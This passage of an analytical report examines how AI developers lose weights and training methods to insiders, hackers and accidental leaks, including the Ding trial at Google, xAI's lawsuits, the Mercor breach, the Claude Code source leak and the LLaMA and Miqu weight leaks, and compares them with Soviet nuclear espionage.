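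Some of the forecast's numbers come from polls at two workshops. In January 2025, a panel of ten guessed that there was a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if they had been selected to avoid this. That guess implies a rate of about 0.36% per person, fairly close to Dean's starting figure.

The larger poll, in November 2024, had 27 respondents and was mainly about weights. In it, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Only 22% thought a government could bring a whole frontier project to level 5 in less than six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had over $100 billion to spend. None of the published questions asked participants to compare the theft of weights with the theft of methods, so the ranking of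 the two is Dean's own judgement.

### The forecast and events in 2026

The forecast's expectations about AI hacking have held up well. Dean expected the best models to solve all 40 problems in Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, by December 2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models were outgrowing the usual tests of these skills. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker*, one person's scorecard of 53 predictions from the scenario, rated AI's discovery of previously unknown software flaws as about a year early, although it rated most of the capability predictions as late. It rated the discovery as early because Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of these flaws.

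AI models that are better at hacking probably threaten weights more than methods. Attackers could already get methods through people, while weights are protected more by technical barriers that these models might break. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, so the net effect is uncertain.

Dean expected companies to reach level 3 for weights in 2026 largely by restricting high-bandwidth connections out of their data centres. This works best for very large models, and he assumed that a frontier model would occupy 8 terabytes by December. The K2 flagship, which is not a frontier model, takes up less than a tenth of that. A thief copying 2.5 terabytes a month, the rate Dean says is needed to steal the larger model, could take the K2 weights in about nine days. If leading developers' models are closer to K2's size, those developers need much tighter bandwidth limits than he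 assumed.

He also thought companies would tighten security in 2026 because their models would by then be speeding up AI research. That incentive may have come later than he expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about as large as the scenario had originally assumed for its starting point.

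The security levels themselves are harder to check from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already be following the practices of levels 1 and 2. Their assessment fits the forecast's level 2 for secrets, but it is an impression, not an audit.

The number of compromised employees is even less certain. In October, authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a meeting room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The alleged method matches one of the six attacks the RAND researchers had added to their list, but a single charge is almost no evidence about whether the true number is 20.

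The scenario's big theft of weights is set in early 2027, so it remains untested. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts an AI-led theft of a closed model's complete weights in the coming year, which suggests that no earlier case was known.

### Whether anyone would notice

The experts had less to say about detection. Dean's panel of ten gave a 47% chance that the American government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. He raised this somewhat for the scenario because he expected the government to be watching more closely by then. The published polls don't include a matching question about the theft of methods.

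A company has fewer chances to notice the theft of methods than the theft of weights. At level 3, its monitoring can flag unusual transfers between compartments, but it cannot record a conversation in a restaurant. Listening devices can also go unnoticed for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. American intelligence did not find the listening device inside it until 1952.

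At level 4, developers can give different people slightly different versions of a recipe and watch for one of the versions to appear elsewhere. An altered number could survive even if the thief memorised the recipe. But the victim would need to see the rival's recipe to spot the alteration, and such recipes are usually secret.

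## Insider cases in court at Google, xAI and OpenAI

Court cases help check the experts' judgements because the parties must describe what an insider took and how the employer found out. Disputes at three American AI companies have reached the courts since 2024. They concern design documents, source code and a hidden recorder, but not stolen weights. Only the Google case has led to a conviction, so much of the information about the other two is still allegation.

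### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about those data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

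The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors built their case on 105 of the documents, sorted into seven categories of trade secret. Three categories covered Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip the company designs itself. They included specifications of the chip's components, details of the machines and larger systems built around it, and designs for the software that divides work among them. Two covered the equivalent machines and software for GPUs. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that runs on it.

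Most of this material belongs with infrastructure code, although Ding took design documents, and the chip specifications go beyond software. None of the seven categories included weights, training data or a training recipe. Someone with the files could learn a lot about how to build and run a large training cluster, but not what to train on it.

### How Google found out

The table follows the prosecutors' account in the indictment. A jury later convicted Ding of the theft.

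| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Made the first upload | Logged network activity but did not notice |
| June 2022 | Received emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup | Did not know |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Did not know about Rongshu |
| 2 May 2023 | Made the last of the main uploads | Did not notice |
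| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan | Did not know |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Did not know until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files from China to a second account | Detected this and questioned him by 8 December |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the pitch, cut off his access, searched his history and found the earlier uploads |

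Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last. Its systems recorded file transfers throughout, and investigators found the uploads once they searched Ding's history. But he had disguised the copying, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google's monitoring detected the smaller upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently did not search further back then. It found the earlier uploads three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a company. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

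The Ding case partly supports the idea that thefts of methods are hard to detect. Copying a thousand files leaves a record, unlike a conversation in a restaurant, but the record reveals the theft only if someone checks it. By the time Google did, Ding had held the latest of the main uploads for almost eight months and the earliest for 19.

### What Ding promised

Rongshu had offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. He later founded Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing large AI clusters. In November 2023 he agreed to give 7% of the company to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor, in return for funding. Four days later he pitched Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's demo day, which The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes as the highlight of the firm's twice-yearly startup camp.

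Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group mentioned Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai that rewards people for bringing expertise to China, promising to help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

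These promises are good evidence of what Ding hoped to sell but weaker evidence of what the files would have let him build, because he was trying to raise money and, prosecutors said, had lied to investors about his credentials.

### Were the files trade secrets?

Information counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and it is valuable because others don't have it. Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents met none of these conditions. They said Google had already published much of the technology in patents and labelled documents so inconsistently that an image of a cartoon was marked "Confidential". More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files.

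His lawyer Lora Krsulich also told the jury that the documents had little value on their own, because it came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. She compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The prosecutors replied that expert witnesses had said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, work that took Google more than ten years. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports both sides' closing arguments.

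The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but it did not have to decide how much time the secrets would save a rival. The prosecution and the defense may both have been partly right about that. A company that designs its own AI chips could save years with Google's specifications, while a startup with no chips and no manufacturer might gain very little.

The number of people with access matters even if the files were properly secret. Many of Google's infrastructure documents were open to 160,000 people, compared with the 1,000 in Dean's forecast. If only one in 10,000 of them were willing to steal, that would still be 16 people.

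### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026, the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

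On 29 June Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions and wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

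The government had based the theft charges on copying between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence of plans involving the Chinese state dated from September 2023 onwards. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give it any secrets. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The case therefore no longer supports the FBI's claim, made after the verdict, that Ding stole on behalf of China's government.

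*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine of $2,500 according to Miller or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The restitution is a poor measure of the files' value to a rival because it is meant to compensate Google for its losses, and Google still had its designs. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

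On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. It accused them of taking part in or supporting a significant theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions are an administrative decision, not a court finding that MiraclePlus received the files.

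No one has shown that a recipient built anything with the documents Ding took. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The convictions did not require proof that he had, because taking the secrets with the intent to profit from them was enough. Neither the indictment nor the Justice Department's account of the trial describes a machine or program that Zhisuan made from the documents. Investigators worked mainly from Ding's devices and accounts in the United States, so they might have missed something in China. The case is strong evidence that an employee can take methods unnoticed for more than a year, but it provides almost no evidence that the theft made a rival more capable.

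### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files in late July, shortly before resigning, and had admitted this in a meeting with the company in August. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still open in June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The admission is therefore xAI's account and not a court's finding.

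If xAI's dates are right, it discovered the copying within about five weeks, far sooner than Google did. Li's departure may have helped, since a company has reason to check what an employee copied before leaving for a competitor. Ding, by contrast, stayed at Google for almost eight months after his main uploads.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for jobs there. This suit was harder to win than the one against Li because xAI also had to show that OpenAI had misused the material. In Li's case, xAI could rely on evidence from its own systems about what Li had copied. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, said xAI needed to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets.

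Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that the complaint described eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She also found no factual allegations that OpenAI had encouraged theft or that the former employees had used stolen secrets in their new jobs (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

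xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, on the grounds that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint focused on Li and on a presentation during OpenAI's recruitment of Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time permanently. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also said that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

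These rulings clear OpenAI of the legal claim, but they don't settle whether any of xAI's methods reached OpenAI. Lin was judging whether the complaint described a violation, and there was no trial of the facts. If a method did reach OpenAI, the best evidence would probably be in OpenAI's code and training records, which xAI could not inspect. A company may be able to tell that a file has left its network but have no way to find out whether a rival used it.

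The presentation is a particularly difficult case. AI companies regularly hire from one another, and candidates routinely describe their earlier work in interviews. A candidate can explain how they fixed an unstable training run without handing over a file. Both the speaker and the listener may be unsure which parts are secret.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device in an executive conference room. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that the device was found behind a television on 30 September and that a second was allegedly found on 5 October in a bag the engineer had left unattended. OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest. He worked on the product team and, according to the complaint, was not authorized to enter the conference room.

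The charge is using, or attempting to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. A court has ordered him to stay in custody. Prosecutors had argued that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He also had a one-way ticket there for a flight three days after his arrest.

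The Justice Department's counterintelligence section helped with the case, but prosecutors have not alleged that any foreign government directed him, and the material released by mid-October gave no motive. The ticket and the personal ties are relevant to whether he might flee, but they are not evidence that he was spying for anyone.

OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. Its statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, which prosecutors allege is what he wanted. According to the complaint, people met there to discuss confidential technical, commercial and strategic matters. The device's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and by mid-October nobody had said publicly what it had captured or whether investigators had been able to read it. There is no evidence so far that a recipient got anything or used it to build something.

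Even a short recording could matter. At 150 words a minute, someone could say the 1 KB of secrets in Dean's test in just over a minute. Executives may spend more time on strategy than on training settings, so many hours of recording might contain no usable method. But a single sentence about which research direction had worked could save a rival months of failed experiments.

The engineer joined in July 2025, so if the allegation is true, the device was there for at most about 15 months, and possibly for only a few days. The alleged theft came to light because the device was found behind a television. OpenAI says it then used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. An employee who relied on memory of a meeting would have left no such physical evidence.

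### Why court cases are a biased sample

Thefts reach court only when someone discovers them and decides to pursue them, so the thieves in these cases are probably unusually careless. Ding pitched his company at a public event while he still worked for Google, and uploaded files from China a week later. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If Ding had stopped copying in May 2023, resigned quietly and avoided publicity, Google might never have searched its logs.

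Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Google's cooperation led to a public trial in which defence lawyers criticised its labelling and told the jury how many people could open its files. xAI lost its suit against OpenAI, which accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees. A company that expects such criticism may prefer to dismiss the employee and say nothing, especially if it can't show that a rival used the material.

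The public record also depends on which cases prosecutors choose to bring. In April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the record overstates the share of thefts with a Chinese connection and leaves out similar thefts that benefit American companies.

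The number of court cases is a poor guide to how common insider theft is, because nobody knows what fraction of thefts companies discover or what fraction of the discovered thefts reach a court. If companies discover a fifth of thefts and a quarter of those reach a court, each case represents 20 thefts. If companies discover four fifths and half of those reach a court, each case represents only 2.5.

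It is also hard to use these cases to compare theft of methods with theft of weights. The lack of a case about stolen weights fits the RAND experts' view that weights are easier to protect from insiders, but a skilled foreign intelligence service that copied a model would be unlikely to appear in an American court. Among thefts of methods, the record probably overrepresents those that involved files rather than conversation or memory, because copying files leaves traces in logs and on devices that investigators can search.

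The delays are biased in the same way, because they can be measured only for thefts that were eventually discovered, such as the one Google took 19 months to find. The typical insider theft of methods may therefore go undetected for longer than the known cases suggest.

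## Breaches and accidental leaks of code, data and weights

Besides losing secrets through employees, developers lose them when hackers break into their own systems, those of suppliers they share data with, or those of customers who have early models. Companies also sometimes publish secrets by mistake. These losses are often easier to study than insider thefts because somebody posts the material or tries to sell it.

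### The breach at Mercor

Mercor is a San Francisco startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training data for AI developers. Nolan (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Google has also been a customer, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The work requires Mercor to know a good deal about what each customer wants its models to learn. It handles datasets and labelling instructions, but has no obvious need for weights or pretraining code.

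In March 2026 hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it, including Mercor's. The company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to people whose personal information it had lost, confirms that an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

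Mercor wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but by its own dates the intruder had access for up to a week. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), LiteLLM's developers had stopped releasing new versions by 25 March, so there was some warning five days before the access ended. On 30 March an extortion group called Lapsus$ announced that it had Mercor's data. It is unclear from Mercor's public statements whether the company had found the intruder before then.

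Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of data. Hartman lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The group also published samples, which Nolan describes as apparent Slack messages, internal ticketing information and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded data but has not confirmed these amounts.

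Even if the amounts are right, they are a poor guide to how much the thieves learned about training. Almost three quarters of the total would be videos and identity documents, and the source code was reportedly for Mercor's own platform. A customer's labelling instructions might fill only a few pages. The amounts are a better guide to how easily a thief can move large files. Four terabytes is more than five times the size of the K2 flagship's weights, and the intruder would have copied it within a week. Dean expected bandwidth limits to protect weights at leading developers, but a supplier may have no such limits.

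### Why Meta stopped, and what is known since

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, said the breach might have exposed customers' data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. Meta did not publicly explain its decision at the time. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running.

The pause shows that Meta took the risk seriously but is weak evidence that any of its methods leaked, because a cautious customer would stop sending material to a supplier before anyone knew what the intruder had taken. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later said it had ended the relationship as part of its security review.

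On 25 June, Mercor announced the results of its investigation, which it had conducted with outside specialists, including Google's security firm Mandiant. It concluded that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms for the work (Mercor (2026)). That explanation is plausible, but other customers may have had instructions and data on Mercor's systems. Mercor privately gave each customer the findings that concerned that customer.

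Mercor also wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. This seems inconsistent with Meta's departure, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but they would presumably notice if its public account contradicted what it had told them.

The theft of data is confirmed, but the theft of training methods is still a reasonable suspicion. Soon after the breach, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it was unclear how much annotated data or knowledge of the labs' processes had leaked. Mercor's June statement narrows the possibilities somewhat, but no customer has published a list of what it lost.

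### What the stolen data might be worth

The thieves allegedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising the buyer exclusive use. Kannegieter points out that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer might get data for a small fraction of what it cost to produce. But the price may also have been low because the sellers hoped to find several buyers, because most of the stolen material was useless for training, or because few companies would risk buying it.

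Expert data is useful to more recipients than most pretraining methods are, because a developer with few chips can fine-tune an open model on worked legal or medical examples. Selling the data to several buyers would also spread it further than an insider would by taking it to one new employer. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers in particular to try to obtain it. There is no public evidence that any developer bought the data or trained a model on it, but a buyer would have good reason to hide the purchase.

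### Suppliers as a shared weak point

A breach at a supplier can expose the methods of several developers at once. The Next Web makes this point about Mercor, whose customers compete with one another. A thief who got labelling rules from three of them could see where all three agreed, which is often more useful than seeing one company's guess.

Each additional supplier also raises the chance of a loss. If a developer uses five data suppliers, and each independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 23%. Improving the developer's own security doesn't change that number, so the developer has to limit what the suppliers hold, for example by having contractors work on its own platform. This keeps the files in one place, although the contractors still read the instructions.

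Insiders at suppliers are also a potential source of leaks. In September 2025 Scale AI, a large data-labelling company backed by Meta, sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies concerning a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. These are only allegations, but they show how information about an AI developer could leak without anyone at the developer doing anything wrong.

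### How Claude Code's source became public

In the same week as the Mercor breach, Anthropic accidentally exposed a large body of code from Claude Code, its coding assistant. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, sends requests to a Claude model and carries out the model's instructions. Companies that want to keep the code of such programs secret normally scramble it before they distribute it. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic released a version with a file that translated the scrambled code back into the original.

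A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The file let anyone read nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (The Hacker News, 2026). It was the company's second such mistake in days. The week before, Fortune (2026) had obtained a draft blog post about a new, more capable tier of model that Anthropic had not announced.

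People copied the code to several public repositories within hours. Anthropic withdrew the release, but by then users had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Programmers also began to rewrite the tool in other languages, and one rewrite, claw-code, appeared within about a day. A rewrite is harder to remove than a copy, because a developer can claim copyright in code but generally not in the ideas behind it.

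The code included Claude Code's agent architecture, its connections to other tools and its execution logic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It showed how the program selects files to give the model, runs the model's commands and handles conversations that get too long. VentureBeat called this "a literal blueprint" for competitors and noted that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year.

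However, that revenue depends heavily on the model, and the leak did not include the model's weights, as Botcrawl's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source in npm Package* points out. A product like this also doesn't need to contain training data, reward code or the software that runs a training cluster. A rival that copied every line would still have to connect the program to its own model. The scrambled version was already on customers' computers, so a determined competitor could have worked out parts of the design before the leak. OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their equivalent tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which suggests that they don't regard this kind of code as their main advantage.

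Product code can still help with training in one way. A rival could build a test environment that resembles Claude Code and train its own model to work well in it. The rival would have to supply the tasks, the grading program and the chips, so the saving is probably small compared with the cost of the training.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

An intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 came closer to a theft of methods. A hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details of the technology's design from their conversations. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

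OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

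The public therefore learned about the theft more than a year after it happened, and only because people told a newspaper. There is no public evidence that anyone used the designs, but outsiders don't know exactly what the hacker read, so they would struggle to recognise those ideas in a competitor's model.

The case is a reason to protect internal messages as well as files, because discussion of an unpublished technique can leak from an ordinary messaging system even when source code and weights stay safe.

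### What followed the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu

The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies were soon widely available.

A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later, a group at Stanford University introduced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned for less than $600 on examples generated by an OpenAI model. University researchers could get LLaMA legitimately, so Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak. The leak mattered more to hobbyists and companies that Meta would not have approved.

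Recipients of the leaked weights saved a great deal of compute. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the largest model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. But the recipients did not get a frontier model, since OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 11 days after the leak.

LLaMA also allows a rough comparison between weights and methods, because its paper described the architecture, the main settings and the data mix. Geng and Liu, of the University of California, Berkeley, used a public reconstruction of the dataset to train their own version, OpenLLaMA. They finished a 7-billion-parameter model in June 2023 and found it comparable to Meta's on most tests. They later released a 13-billion-parameter model, but none as large as Meta's biggest. The leak made the whole family of models available to everyone in a week, whereas a team with a training cluster needed about three months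 to produce the smaller ones from the published method.

The leaked LLaMA weights lost most of their value within five months, because in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which was better and which most companies could use commercially. Other developers kept using LLaMA's architecture. The Chinese company 01.AI, for example, acknowledged that year that it had based the structure of its Yi models on it. This supports the idea that a method can stay useful longer than the weights it produces, though these developers had Meta's published paper, and a stolen method might have reached far fewer people.

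The second leak involved the French company Mistral. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only as a paid service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the file was a compressed copy of an old model.

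Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand that the site remove Miqu. Users then published modified versions of Miqu and combinations with other models. The leak probably did Mistral little harm, because the company had built Miqu from Llama 2 and released a stronger model, Mistral Large, within a month.

Both sets of weights leaked from people outside the company who had received a copy with the developer's permission, so the leaks reveal little about how well developers protect weights that never leave their own servers. No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public since Miqu. Like the lack of court cases, this does not rule out a theft by a state.

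### The incidents compared

| Incident | Item lost | How it was noticed | Time until public | Could the owner recall it? | Known use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Discussions of model designs | Not publicly known | More than a year | No | None |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone posted a link on a forum | Immediately | No, despite takedown requests | Wide use and modification |
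| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Users recognised its answers | Immediately; origin confirmed in three days | No, and Mistral did not try | Modified versions |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Product source code | An outside researcher found it | About a day | No, despite withdrawal of the release | Copies and rewrites |
| Mercor, 2026 | Personal data; possibly labelling rules and training data | Mercor says it detected the intruder; Lapsus$ announced the theft | About a week | No, if the thieves kept or sold copies | None |

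The losses that became public quickly did so because somebody wanted an audience, a buyer or credit for the discovery. The OpenAI hacker apparently wanted none of these, and the theft stayed out of the news for over a year. A foreign intelligence service would behave more like that hacker than like Lapsus$, whether it stole weights or methods. How quickly people noticed LLaMA and Miqu is therefore a poor guide to how soon a developer would notice that a spy had copied its weights.

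The column on use has a similar bias. People who downloaded LLaMA had little reason to hide it and often published what they built, but a company that trained on stolen labelling rules would keep that secret.

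## What earlier thieves built from nuclear and chip-making secrets

No public AI case shows what a thief built with stolen methods. Older thefts are more informative because historians, inspectors and courts have worked out what the recipients made. The best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons and computer chips. The recipients nearly always got designs, manufacturing recipes and the skills of experienced engineers, which are the equivalent of AI methods.

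### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of an American design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, two spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, each gave the design to Soviet intelligence. The second copy was useful as a check on the first, which the FBI could have planted. This mattered to the leaders of the Soviet programme, who had reason to think they would be executed if the test failed.

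The spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, the two most important spies, reported on ways of enriching uranium. Russell McNutt provided plans of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Alan Nunn May provided data on a Canadian reactor. The Soviets also learned a lot from the Smyth Report, an official history that the US government published five days after Hiroshima. It left out the most technical secrets, but Soviet engineers used it as a list of the problems they had to solve. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the essay quotes, thinks that knowing the general outline of the American programme saved the Soviets more time than the officials who released the report had expected.

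Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took more than 80%. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining. Fuchs handed over the bomb design in June 1945, but the Soviet Union could not use it without plutonium, and it did not start its first industrial plutonium reactor until June 1948.

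The stolen plutonium design still helped the Soviet Union with its shortage of material. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the ore the Soviet Union had was better suited to making plutonium than to enriching uranium, so the design let it take the easier route. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the failure to protect information undermined the attempt to control materials. Chip export controls could have the same weakness if a stolen method lets a rival do more with the chips it has.

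In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By his estimate, spying shortened the project from six or seven years to four. This is plausible because Soviet designers were already working on a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951.

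Some historians think the saving was smaller. Alex Wellerstein points out that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the programme, distrusted the stolen papers and used them largely to check his scientists' results. Many of those scientists had to rediscover what the papers already contained. A rival AI company that wanted to hide a theft from its own staff would face a similar problem, since it could tell few of its researchers where an idea came from.

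All these estimates assume a recipient with excellent physicists and almost unlimited labour. The Soviet Union of 1945 was therefore more like a rival AI developer with a lot of compute than like a small state or group.

### One set of centrifuge designs, three countries

Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or, with more enrichment, for weapons. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up a company called Urenco to build them. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco. He spent 16 days at a Urenco plant in 1974, translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not return to his job. He took designs for two types of centrifuge and the names of about 100 companies that supplied parts.

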